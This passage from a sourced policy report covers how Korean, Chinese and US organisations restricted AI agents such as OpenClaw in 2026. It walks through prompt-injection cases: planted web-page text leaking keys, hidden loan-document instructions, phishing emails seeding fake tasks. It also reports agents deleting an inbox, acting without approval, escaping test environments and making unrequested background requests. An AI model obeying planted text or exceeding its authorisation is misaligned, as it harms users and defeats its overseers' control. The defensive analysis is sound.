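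Kim's argument is stronger against another feature of the bans. The notices applied to developers, the employees best placed to find out what the agent could safely do, and the reports mention no test machine or approval process for those who wanted to try it. If the companies offered neither, they gave up that knowledge or left staff to gain it without the company's knowledge. That week, Fortune (2026) quoted Ben Seri, a co-founder of the security firm Zafran Security, as saying of OpenClaw that "the only rule is that it has no rules". This helps explain why a company might accept the loss, since an employer can hardly set conditions for a tool that each user can change at will, and a flat ban is quick to issue.

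### Kakao connects OpenClaw to its own services

Around the end of April 2026, less than three months after its ban became public, Kakao announced that customers could use OpenClaw with its PlayMCP platform. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Developers register tools on PlayMCP, which Kakao opened in July 2025. That November, Kakao added a "Toolbox" that lets users choose tools and use them in external AI services through a single Kakao account (Kakao, 2025).

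Kakao's PlayMCP platform, which already worked with Claude and ChatGPT, added support for OpenClaw. DigitalToday reports that the platform's tools include KakaoTalk's chat with oneself, a calendar, maps, gifts and the music service Melon, along with about 200 from outside Kakao. To connect, a user agrees to share the necessary data and pastes text that PlayMCP generates into OpenClaw's chat window. Kakao protects this step with a one-time token that expires after ten minutes. The user can disconnect at any time from the settings menu.

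These safeguards deal with stolen credentials. A token is useless to an attacker who gets it after ten minutes, but planted text works without a token because it acts through an agent the user has already connected. If a user links the calendar and also lets OpenClaw read web pages, a malicious page could contain instructions to look up the week's appointments. If the agent can also send data out, all three of Willison's conditions are present, and the disconnect button helps only if the user notices the attack.

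DigitalToday's report does not mention the staff ban, and Kakao does not appear to have announced that it had ended or extended the ban, so it is unknown whether the ban was still in force at the end of April. The integration is poor evidence that Kakao had lifted it. Somebody at Kakao presumably ran OpenClaw to test the connection, but they could have done so on a separate machine outside the internal network, which the February wording did not forbid.

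Kakao can consistently bar OpenClaw for staff and support it for customers because it bears much less of the injection risk when customers use the agent, even though the risk itself is no smaller. On an employee's work computer, OpenClaw could read whatever the employee can read, which might include Kakao's code and other people's personal data, and Kakao would be responsible for any leak. A customer runs the agent on a private computer and connects it only to selected tools, and Kakao decides what its own tools can do. If planted text misdirects the agent there, the customer, who agreed to share the data, bears the first loss.

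Kakao also had good reason to make its services available through the agents its customers already used. You Yong-ha, who leads the work on connecting Kakao's services to AI, said that PlayMCP aims for "openness" so that developers can test their tools with various AI services and reach more people. Kakao also faced growing competition. *Naver, Kakao pivot to platform-based AI agents amid global competition* (Lee, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's mobile app had about 18.76 million monthly users in South Korea in October 2026, up 43.8% in a year. By then, Kakao was developing assistants and shopping features inside KakaoTalk and hoped that its AI business would break even in 2028.

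Nam (2026) reports in *Why Naver, Coupang block, Gmarket, SSG embrace AI agent shopping* that Naver stopped an outside agent called Pickle from signing in on users' behalf, while the online retailer Coupang changed its terms to require that agents have prior written approval or use a method it permits. Smaller rivals gave agents limited access. Industry officials attribute the difference to business models, saying that the large platforms depend on advertising and data about shoppers and lose some of both when an agent does the shopping.

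Kakao and Naver barred OpenClaw for staff within the same few weeks, but Kakao is open to customers' agents and Naver is not. A company's rules for customers are therefore a poor guide to its rules for employees. Kakao's openness also makes it less likely that it barred OpenClaw to shield its own AI products from a competitor. That motive is harder to rule out for Naver, although the commercial explanation that Nam reports concerns shoppers, not staff.

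### Meta's reported ban

The evidence that Meta barred OpenClaw is much weaker. It comes from an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, with a summary that is labelled as AI-written. According to the entry, *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*, major technology companies "including Meta" banned the agent over fears of privacy breaches and unpredictable behaviour. The entry includes no statement from Meta, no date for the ban, and no indication of whether it covered all staff or one team.

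The same database's entry on the Korean bans, OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), shows how much such a summary can differ from what a company said. It gives "security vulnerabilities" as the companies' reason, but the only company that explained its ban publicly spoke of information assets. It also attributes "incidents of data exposure" to OpenClaw, yet classifies the case only as a hazard because no actual harm had been reported. The Meta entry calls for the same caution, so this report treats the reasons in it as ones the database attributes to the company, not ones the company stated.

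OpenClaw behaved unpredictably for at least one Meta employee. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March 2026 that the company's director of AI safety had watched OpenClaw begin mass-deleting her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. The account does not blame an attacker. It also does not establish whether Meta had a ban at the time, since she may have been using a private machine and mailbox.

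Meta was meanwhile using its own agents, well before it launched Muse, its personal agent for consumers. It confirmed to Axios (*Welcome to the AI agent arms race*, 2026) that an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw had posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. According to The Information, cited by Axios, another employee followed the advice, which gave staff access to sensitive company and customer information. Meta said it had no evidence that anyone had looked at the information. If Meta did bar OpenClaw, it was not because it had given up on agents of that kind. An in-house agent lets the employer set the permissions and keep the logs, but this one still caused a security incident without any prompt injection.

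## China's notices to state bodies and banks

On 11 March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the country's largest banks, had received notices in the preceding days warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. None of the notices is public. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* carries Bloomberg's full account, which relies on people who asked to remain anonymous because the announcement was private. The industry ministry and the commission that supervises state-owned companies did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions. Parashuraman (2026), in *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, reports that Reuters could not immediately verify the story either.

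### What the notices required

The notices differed in strictness, and Bloomberg had better sources for some of the restrictions than for others.

| Restriction | Who was covered | Bloomberg's source |
|---|---|---|
| Warning against installing OpenClaw on office devices | Government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks | People familiar with the matter |
| Order to tell superiors about existing installations, for security checks and possible removal | Several of these organisations | Some of those people |
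| Ban on installing it on office computers, and on personal phones that use the company's network | Certain employees, including some at state-run banks and government agencies | Some of those people |
| Extension of the ban to relatives | Families of military personnel | One person |
| Prior approval before any use | Recipients of other notices, whom Bloomberg did not identify | People familiar with the matter |

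The last of these is conditional approval, not a ban, but some coverage omitted the distinction. The Tom's Hardware headline *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* presents the notices as a general ban, although the article describes a warning.

The order to report existing installations could show employers who already has the software, which a ban alone would not, but it depends on employees admitting they have it. The rule on phones also has a gap, since a phone on mobile data is not using the company's network. An employer could hardly enforce a ban on soldiers' families, and the report of that ban is the least certain part of the story because it comes from a single anonymous source.

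### Security, the trifecta and control

The people who described the notices gave Bloomberg security as the only reason for them. Outside cybersecurity experts pointed more specifically to the lethal trifecta. Bloomberg's reporters added a political explanation, writing that President Xi Jinping has long seen data as a pillar of national security and that Beijing was also concerned about losing control of a potentially ground-breaking technology. They compared this with the Communist Party's earlier campaign to rein in Alibaba and other internet companies.

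The reporters did not attribute the political explanation to any official, and they noted that the government's own warnings had focused mostly on the technology. The explanation is still plausible, because an official who connected OpenClaw to a foreign language model would be sending office documents abroad in normal use, even with no attacker involved. If that was Beijing's main worry, a Chinese agent running on Chinese servers would resolve it, but the risk of prompt injection would remain.

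### Prompt injection in the official guidance

On 10 March CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team, published a warning about OpenClaw that named prompt injection among the key threats, ahead of mistakes by the agent, malicious plugins and ordinary software flaws. In CNCERT's example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page and OpenClaw leaks system keys after reading it (CGTN, 2026). CNCERT also criticised the agent's "inherently weak default security configurations" (The Hacker News, 2026). It advised people who meant to keep using OpenClaw to isolate it, for example in a container (a closed-off software environment), keep its management port off the public internet, and install plugins only from trusted sources.

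The industry ministry's vulnerability database, the NVDB, followed on 11 March with guidelines that Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) describes as "six dos and six don'ts". The full text, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026), covers four uses of OpenClaw: office work, software development and operations, personal assistance, and financial trading. It mentions prompt injection once, under personal assistance, where planted text might make the agent run dangerous commands or let an attacker take it over. The entry on office work, the use closest to that of a ministry or bank, instead lists malicious plugins, attacks spreading through the internal network, leaks from connected databases, and missing audit records. The entry on trading includes "memory poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the agent's memory. This is close to prompt injection and resembles the financial-report attack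 that IMDA later described.

Where the term appears has little significance, because an office agent reads text from strangers just as a personal one does, and the NVDB tells all users to avoid unfamiliar websites and untrusted documents. That advice is sensible against injection, but nobody can follow it strictly while using an agent that reads incoming email.

The NVDB's guidelines forbid unapproved OpenClaw agents on an organisation's internal network, which is nearly the same rule as in the mildest notices. They also suggest that Party and government bodies protect themselves with security tools and mainstream antivirus software. This advice would have little point if the notices required every such body to keep OpenClaw out.

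The central bank's public statement was milder. At its annual technology conference on 11 March, it called for the "active, prudent, safe and orderly advancement" of AI in finance (Jiang, 2026, *Lenders unveil own OpenClaw AI versions*). The reported wording mentions neither OpenClaw nor prompt injection, and it reads at least as much like encouragement as like the warning Tom's Hardware describes.

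The National Internet Finance Association, an industry body backed by the central bank, gave financial institutions firmer advice on 15 March, according to Yicai Global's *China Internet Finance Body Urges Caution on OpenClaw Use in Financial Sector*. It told them not to install OpenClaw on devices used for customer information, transfers, risk reviews or transactions. Its reasons were that attackers could exploit the agent's high default permissions and relatively weak security settings to steal data or manipulate transactions (Zhou (2026), in *Industry body warns of OpenClaw risks in financial sector*). High permissions make a successful injection much more damaging, but Zhou's account does not mention planted text.

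Other warnings that month dealt largely with problems an administrator could fix. Cui (2026) reports in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* that a centre under the Ministry of Public Security found many installations open to the internet. According to an alert, remote access required no authentication and the software might store keys and chat records unencrypted. On 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China advised individuals to keep OpenClaw off everyday work computers and run it on a dedicated device, in a virtual machine or in a container.

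The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center warned that attackers could take over an agent used in a factory by manipulating its instructions or poisoning its supply chain. But the center's first concern was that an agent might ignore its operator and stop a production line or damage equipment. It told companies never to connect OpenClaw directly to industrial control networks.

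Prompt injection was one of several dangers Chinese officials warned about in the week of the notices, and no public source shows how much it influenced the decision to send them. A bank's IT department could have wanted OpenClaw removed because of the exposed ports alone. A notice from Shanghai Jian Qiao University, a private institution, lists prompt injection second of five core risks, after exposure to the internet. The fifth is fraud by strangers who charge a fee to install OpenClaw and may plant malware while doing it.

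### Subsidies and Chinese versions

While state bodies were warning staff off OpenClaw, local governments were offering money to companies that built on it. Shenzhen's Longgang district was seeking comments on a draft policy with subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000), according to Tom's Hardware. The Star mentions similar offers in other cities, including Wuxi. Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax had released their own variants, advertised as simple to install. MiniMax launched its agent, MaxClaw, in late February, and excitement over OpenClaw helped push its shares up nearly 640% in the two months after its listing.

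One local government, Shenzhen's Futian district, even launched a localised version of OpenClaw, called DinTal Claw, on the weekend before Bloomberg's report. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) describes it as able to break down complex tasks, schedule them and make decisions by itself. It was the latest version of the "AI digital employees" system that the district had introduced in 2025.

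To explain the mixed signals, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators respond to new technologies extraordinarily quickly, but that people were adopting OpenClaw and similar tools even faster. Haste may account for some of the inconsistency, but most of it disappears if the notices are read as a rule about who decides whether to use an agent. The subsidies were for companies developing products. The notices were aimed at staff who installed an agent on their own, and some notices let staff ask for permission. In Futian, the district government had chosen the agent itself, so it could control how staff used it.

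Large state-owned banks soon made the same choice. In March Gu Shu, the chairman of Agricultural Bank of China, said the bank had launched an agent called ABCClaw. By mid-April Postal Savings Bank of China had its own, PSBC-Claw. Jiang presents both as the banks' versions of OpenClaw, but PSBC-Claw builds on a different open-source framework, openJiuwen. Analysts told Jiang that banks cannot deploy open-source agents directly and have to run them privately with stronger safeguards. The banks' move is therefore weak evidence on whether staff may now install OpenClaw itself.

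It does suggest that the banks were not avoiding agents altogether. PSBC-Claw gathers outside information around the clock, analyses it and sends alerts to staff. This constantly exposes it to untrusted content, but the work doesn't require access to customers' records or a way to send data out. The bank says it controls the system's data access, skills and outputs. If those controls hold, planted text might trigger a false alert but could not make the system leak an account number. The bank also plans to extend the agent to credit services and risk management, where it would probably need more sensitive data.

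ABCClaw, which helps the bank's relationship managers check data on environmental projects and draft due diligence reports, has a different weakness. A borrower could hide instructions in a project document to try to get a more favourable report, without stealing anything. Neither bank has reported such an attack. Lou Feipeng, a researcher at Postal Savings Bank, advised banks to start with small pilots in low-risk work and expand after checking the results. Western security agencies made similar recommendations two weeks later.

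### Rules for agents after March

The official documents that followed gave guidance on using agents rather than banning them. On 31 March China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published draft guidance on OpenClaw and similar agents. According to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026), the draft covered installation, configuration, use and removal, along with supply chains and organisational oversight. Trivium China's *TC260 drafts OpenClaw guidelines* (2026) describes it as advice on "shadow agents", which users install themselves. TC260 published the final version on 1 July. Its title, as given in USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, refers to "intelligent agents" in general, and it is intended to help organisations assess, run and retire them securely.

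The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, planned to begin trials of trustworthiness standards for agents in late March. It then helped write a deployment guide for the country's AI industry alliance. According to the guide (AIIA, 2026), finance, manufacturing and government were already piloting OpenClaw on privately run systems with isolated networks and minimal permissions. Tencent's cloud business, another main contributor, had an interest in presenting such pilots as normal, but the guide is still evidence that the March notices did not end the use of OpenClaw in government and finance.

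The most important document is the set of joint guidelines on agents that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued on 8 May. In sensitive sectors, the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators will decide which uses to permit and can require registration, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses, including "office work", the guidelines rely mainly on self-assessment and industry self-regulation. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) does not list the sensitive sectors, so it is unclear which rules apply to an agent on a ministry official's computer. Geopolitechs expects agents in finance and government services to face the stricter rules.

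The same guidelines encourage government departments to explore agents that assist with administrative approvals and answer questions about policy. They also support a national target, set in August 2025, of more than 70% adoption of new AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, says in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* that the guidelines give governments, public institutions and state-owned companies rules for pilots and wider use. A permanent ban on agents across the state sector would be hard to reconcile with these policies.

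The May guidelines do not name prompt injection, though the risks they list include data poisoning, privacy leaks, software vulnerabilities and loss of control. They also require that agents never exceed what the user has authorised, and an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email breaks that requirement. If David C is right, no supplier can promise to meet it for an agent with broad permissions.

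City governments are also buying their own agents. A tender from Shanghai Government Procurement offers up to 66 million yuan for shared agents and knowledge bases on the city's AI platform, with work running until the end of 2027. The tender is undated, so it may have been planned before the notices.

Beijing does not appear to have publicly withdrawn, renewed or extended the March notices, so some offices may still be enforcing them, but they matter less than they did. By September, enthusiasm for OpenClaw had faded in China, and more copies of it were running in the US than in China, according to *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026). A bank with its own agent also loses little by continuing to forbid OpenClaw.

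## American banks' limits on outside and in-house agents

By autumn 2026, several of the largest American banks were blocking or restricting outside AI agents that tried to act inside customers' accounts. On 23 November, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported that large and mid-sized banks were also tightening limits on their own agents. An in-house agent works for the bank, in areas such as wealth management and payments. An outside agent, such as Meta's Muse or OpenAI's Dots, works for a customer who has given it a banking login, so blocking it is a rule for customers, not a workplace ban. No executive or spokesperson whom reporters quoted on either restriction named prompt injection.

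### New limits on the banks' own agents

Reuters' sources, all unnamed, said the new limits were a reaction to incidents in 2026 when experimental AI models escaped their test environments and got into other organisations' systems. Nobody had planted text to make the models do this, so the incidents were not prompt injection. After the incidents, several banks set up teams to examine their own systems, and one source said the best-known incident had made banks more hesitant to adopt the latest models.

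Some of the measures would also limit the damage if planted text misled an agent.

| Measure | Reuters' sources for it | Effect on a successful injection |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents from critical systems | Four | The agent cannot make changes in those systems, whatever the text tells it to do |
| Restrict the agent's credentials, activities and systems | Two | The attacker gains only what the agent's own account allows |
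| Keep passwords and records out of reach | One | The agent cannot leak what it cannot read |
| Limit how long an agent can keep working | One | Cuts short a slow attack, but not one that takes seconds |
| Isolate test environments from daily operations | Two | None once the agent is doing real work |
| Prepare to keep operating if an agent has to be shut down | One | None on the theft itself, though the bank can afford to switch the agent off sooner |

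Suppose a bank's agent reads loan applications, looks up each applicant's file and drafts a reply. An applicant hides a sentence in an attached document that tells the agent to copy other borrowers' details into its answer. The agent can't do this if it can open only that applicant's file. If it can search the whole customer database, a time limit is little help, because the copying takes only a moment. The attack may also continue after the time limit if the agent keeps a memory between sessions. IMDA warned that planted instructions can survive a restart.

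The measures in the table limit what happens after an agent obeys planted text, which is also what David C recommends. None of them keeps such text away from the agent or makes the agent less likely to obey it. The loan agent still has to read documents from strangers and at least one confidential file, so some exposure is unavoidable.

In *Banks Are Getting Scared of AI Agents, Including Their Own* (Gil, 2026), one of Reuters' sources said that banks are starting to treat agents more like employees, with their own credentials and permissions. Unlike the assistant in the purchasing example, an agent with its own account leaves its own record of activity, and the bank can give it fewer rights than the person it assists. An agent would undo this separation if it began using an employee's credentials, and banks are also exploring ways to detect that.

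Banks are reviewing "kill switches" to disconnect agents that malfunction or are compromised by an attacker. A kill switch works against an injection only if somebody notices the injection in time. In Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026), Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI regards the switch as the last line of defence and would rather give each agent a narrow job. Many companies outside banking are similarly cautious. Infosys and HfS Research surveyed 500 large companies and found that 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

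The banks' measures closely match the usual advice on prompt injection. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviews more than 80 comments that companies, trade bodies and researchers sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body. The commenters broadly agreed that indirect prompt injection was the greatest threat to agents. They most often recommended isolation, monitoring while the agent runs, and least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. So a bank that adopted such limits because of escaped models would have a reason to keep them even if it stopped worrying about escapes.

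### What regulators asked about

Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), published on 13 June, reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks about some of these controls in routine examinations. The regulators asked banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked how banks protect client data, what humans oversee, which vendors and subcontractors are involved, whether the banks have kill switches, and what the banks would do if a system failed.

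The three people who described the questions said the regulators were not yet telling banks what to do. In April the OCC had announced that it planned to join the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in formally asking how banks use AI, including agents. Such a request imposes no rules, but rules can follow it.

The June questions and the November measures both cover kill switches and contingency plans. The incidents may therefore have sped up work that examiners had already prompted, though the overlap does not prove it. Reuters does not mention prompt injection among the examiners' questions. Even so, a bank that expects the same questions at its next examination is unlikely to drop the controls soon.

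### The security case against outside agents

JPMorgan Chase has been the most open about why it blocks outside agents. On an earnings call on 13 October, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that letting in just any outside agent was "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", and added, "You don't want rogue agents." According to a spokesperson cited in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026), the bank blocks any third-party agent it detects from using a customer's credentials to access accounts. Customers may still share their data through open banking providers, which pass account information to other apps with the customer's permission.

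Other banks have said less. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who said that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking third-party agents and that Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", so its block may be a precaution. Gil reports that Citi's chief executive, Jane Fraser, when asked about Muse, said banks would not abandon controls that protect customers and the financial system.

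Dimon did not say what he meant by "rogue", which can mean several things. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from an association of leading AI developers, calls prompt injection a "core driver" of what it terms rogue action. NIST separates the danger of a model reading hostile text from that of a model doing harm with no attacker involved. At a Chicago event earlier in October, he had warned that people assume AI will act properly on their behalf when it may not, which applies to an agent's own mistakes at least as well as to an attack.

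The banks' more immediate problem is that they often cannot tell who is using an account. Most banks require customers to log in themselves, but a customer can give an agent the password. In American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, one expert, Ward, describes building working agents in about ten minutes and doubts that his own bank's systems would have distinguished their activity from his. An agent that uses the customer's phone, internet address and login looks like the customer. Mills' sources said that many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions, and that some agents had contacted call centres.

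This also weakens the block, because JPMorgan can refuse only the agents it detects. It can more easily stop a widely used product that identifies itself than a careful customer's home-built agent, which may get past the block.

Prompt injection makes the shared login more dangerous, though the banks have not cited it. A personal agent may have access to an account and read email and web pages in the same session. If it follows a planted instruction to pay an invoice, the bank receives a payment order from the right device with the right password. *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, similarly argues that an agent with bad instructions can do far more damage when it has access to email or bank accounts.

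### Who pays when an agent goes wrong

Banks also worry about liability. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) told customers that terms covering third-party AI tools would take effect on 24 November. The agreement, as quoted by Gil, warns that "Your use of any AI Agent is AT YOUR OWN RISK". Except where the law provides otherwise, it treats any transaction an agent initiates as authorised by the customer, even if the agent went beyond what the customer intended.

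Under those terms, a customer whose agent paid a planted invoice would initially be treated as having authorised the payment, though they might still recover the money under consumer law. The clause doesn't distinguish between an agent that an attacker misled and one that made a mistake. It also suggests that Wells Fargo expects some agents to get into accounts despite its controls.

Dimon may have made a similar argument. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026) repeats a post from a headline account on X, which quoted or paraphrased him as saying that responsibility for misuse could shift to customers. This is weaker evidence than Wells Fargo's published terms. In September, a coalition of global banks had raised a related concern that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. Revell's *Banks warn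 AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (2026) reports that the coalition also saw such shopping as in danger of outpacing consumer protections and industry standards.

### The bank associations' comment to NIST

In January, NIST asked for public comments on securing agents and gave indirect prompt injection as an example of the risks (Federal Register, 2026). The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association replied jointly in March, months before these blocks became news. They asked for voluntary guidance that does not favour any one technology (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use*, 2026).

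The associations proposed a "nutrition label" for agents that would list an agent's purpose, the data it depends on and its safeguards without exposing sensitive details. They also asked for designs that banks could follow when one institution's software deals with another's, including monitoring and rapid shutdown for higher-risk actions. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides*, they wrote that such guides would help a bank work out "which automated system is acting", what that system may do and what records exist if something goes wrong. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they also wanted reference materials for "secure counterparty interactions", or safe dealings between the two sides of a transaction.

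Neither of those two accounts reports a position on prompt injection from the associations. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the comment addresses NIST's question about threats, which covers injection. But the recommendations are about identity, authority and records, the same gaps that banks later complained of with outside agents. The recommendations are not evidence that banks restrict agents because of planted text, and the associations did not ask NIST to support a ban.

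Smaller banks had similar priorities. *Guidance on AI agent systems must reflect the realities of community banking*, from the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), called for a "Know Your Agent" approach, similar to the checks that banks make on new customers. It also called for "constrained deployments by default" in high-risk environments, which would help against prompt injection because a constrained agent has less to leak.

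Better identification of agents would help more with liability than with prompt injection. In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the authentication standards body FIDO Alliance, says banks are right to block or limit agents until they have verifiable credentials. The alliance is working on digital credentials that would let an agent prove who authorised it and for what. Meta is developing its own standard, Poppy, with the customer service company Sierra. A properly identified agent can still read a planted invoice and pay it. But if its credential allows payments only to named recipients and up to a fixed sum, the bank can refuse a payment outside those limits without working out why the agent requested it.

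### The commercial motive

Banks could also lose money if customers start banking through someone else's agent. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, from June, quotes Daniela Hawkins of the consulting firm Capco, who warned that customers may open their AI agent instead of their bank's app, and that a bank that did not adapt could become "a ledger in the background". Richard Crone, a payments consultant, predicted that ChatGPT's finance features would "eat their lunch", because whoever enrols the customer controls the relationship. The article cites a TD Bank survey in which 55% of Americans said they use AI to help manage their finances, up from 10% a year earlier.

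Banks also risk losing deposits. An agent could move idle cash to whichever account pays the most interest, which many people never do themselves. 김 (2026), in *AI가 고객 계좌에 멋대로 접속⋯美은행 '비상'* (roughly, "AI enters customers' accounts at will, US banks on alert"), reports an economist's warning that many agents doing this at once could cause a bank run. Losing cheap deposits would be a commercial problem for a single bank long before it threatened the financial system.

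Hawkins and Crone described what banks stand to lose, but neither they nor any bank has said that banks block agents for this reason. The existing rules do not show whether it is the reason. JPMorgan lets customers share data through open banking providers, which a bank trying to keep AI companies away from its customers might want to prevent. Muse already uses one such provider, Plaid, to show people their balances, transactions and investments. But reading a balance does not move a deposit, so a bank that cared only about keeping deposits could set the same limits as one that cared only about fraud.

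Once agents carry reliable credentials, it should be easier to tell whether a bank blocks them for security or business reasons. A bank with only security concerns could then admit agents that have narrow permissions and clear liability. A bank that still refused them would look more like Naver, which blocked an outside shopping agent because of its business model, according to industry officials. Crone advised banks to admit agents on the banks' own terms, by extending existing open banking channels.

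### Why the two kinds of agent get different rules

A bank can limit its own agent without limiting anyone else, because it issues the agent's credentials, chooses which systems the agent can enter, keeps the logs and can turn the agent off. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, an association for auditors and IT governance specialists, told Daly that a company should reassess its controls when it updates an agent's model, connects a new tool, changes a prompt or widens the agent's mandate. A bank can do that for an agent it runs, but Meta can change Muse without asking JPMorgan, and JPMorgan cannot see what else Muse has read.

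An outside agent with a customer's password can do everything the customer can. The bank cannot restrict the agent on that login without also restricting the customer, so it can only allow or refuse the session. An in-house agent saves the bank work, which gives it a reason to accept some risk, but an outside agent mainly benefits the customer and the agent's supplier. Chinese state banks likewise built their own agents while authorities warned staff against using OpenClaw, and even the American banks that barred staff from ChatGPT in 2023 now run agents internally.

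Some outside agents can already get limited permissions where a separate channel exists. Mills reports that most banks have authorised read-only access, which lets an agent view an account but not act on it, or are moving towards it. The German bank Scalable Capital went further in August by letting customers use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to prepare trades. The customer must approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. Planted text could still lead an assistant to suggest a bad investment, but not to transfer the customer's money to someone else.

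Read-only access protects a customer's money better than their information. Muse can both read account data and send email, so an injected instruction could make it email a customer's balances and mortgage details to an outsider. The bank would see only a permitted request for data, and the leak would happen through the customer's email account, where the bank has no controls.

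## Personal agents that staff bring to work

Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, both launched in September 2026, can reach a customer's bank account, and they can also reach an employer's data if an employee connects them to a work account. The employee does not have to install anything on a work computer, so a ban like Kakao's, which covered the internal network and work devices, may miss these agents. Figures from a security company suggest that staff at many companies began using them within weeks, but the figures do not show whether anyone was breaking a rule.

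### How an agent gets into a work mailbox

Muse runs in Meta's cloud. SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026) describes a dedicated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that holds both the agent and the user's data.

Suppose the employee in the purchasing example signs up for an agent of this kind on a private phone and asks it to handle the work mailbox. The employee taps "Allow" on a consent screen to let the app read mail, see the calendar and open files. The email provider then gives the agent's supplier a token that grants this access without the password. The supplier's servers use it to fetch mail directly from the email provider's servers. The messages do not pass through the work laptop or the office network, so security software on either cannot block them.

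Microsoft 365 lets any employee give an app access to their own mailbox unless an administrator has changed the setting, as Heaton (2026) notes in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, a guide for the British consultancy Steelwise. Heaton also describes three other routes, and a ban on work devices covers only the app on the laptop.

| Route | Effect of a ban on work devices | Where an employer can stop it |
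|---|---|---|
| "Allow" button on a consent screen | None, if the employee uses a private phone | Consent settings of the company's email and file services |
| Access key that the employee creates and hands over | None, once the agent has the key | Limits on who may create keys, and logs of new ones |
| Work password that the employee gives to the agent | None, if the agent signs in from its supplier's computers | A rule that only approved devices may open the account |
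| App on the work laptop | Forbids the app, and the IT department can block it | The laptop |

On 17 September Meta released a Mac version of Muse that can also access local files, messages, notes and the calendar with the user's permission (Columbus, 2026, *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*). A device ban is still useful against that version.

An employer may struggle to notice that an employee has connected an agent. Lorica (2026) observes in *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work* that a company's audit logs attribute the agent's work to the employee. According to xAI's documentation, its agent Grok Bot acts as the signed-in employee and has no identity of its own. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reports that more than two thirds of organisations cannot clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

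An agent may also work when nobody has asked it to. Heaton describes a test in which NewCore, a company that sells controls for AI agents, gave Grok Bot to its own staff. Over five days, two bots made 31 requests to calendars, email and other work services while nobody was talking to them, in some cases with the laptop shut. One owner had turned down the bot's offer of a morning check-in four times. The bots obtained no data, but only because NewCore required the owner to approve each request. xAI told NewCore that these background check-ins were a built-in feature, and added a setting that lets administrators turn them off.

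An agent that reads a work mailbox unattended is exposed to prompt injection because some of the email comes from attackers. Heaton cites a Malwarebytes account, based on Barracuda research, of phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. In one email, the hidden instruction was to add a fake priority task, changing a supplier's bank details, to the assistant's summary of the inbox. This can work even if the assistant has no permission to make payments, because an employee who trusts the summary may carry out the task.

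### What the workplace figures measure

Lorica reports that Muse "touched corporate data" at 6% of companies on its launch day and at 39% within six weeks. Dots reached 18% in two weeks. The figures come from Jazz, a security company founded in 2024 that sells data loss prevention software, which monitors for sensitive information leaving an organisation, so Jazz gains if employers worry about unapproved agents. Jazz was also expanding its sales channels at the time. Villamil's *AI-powered DLP gets a second act with Jazz and CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that it had won a start-up competition run by CrowdStrike, a larger security company, and joined CrowdStrike's software platform.

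Lorica does not give the number of companies, define "touched", or say whether any of them had banned Muse or Dots, and each omission limits what the figures can show.

The sample probably consists of Jazz's own customers. MassMutual Ventures, which invests in Jazz, says Jazz's product uses monitoring software on "endpoints", the computers that staff use. Companies that pay for such monitoring are presumably more worried about leaks than most, and their staff may behave differently from staff elsewhere.

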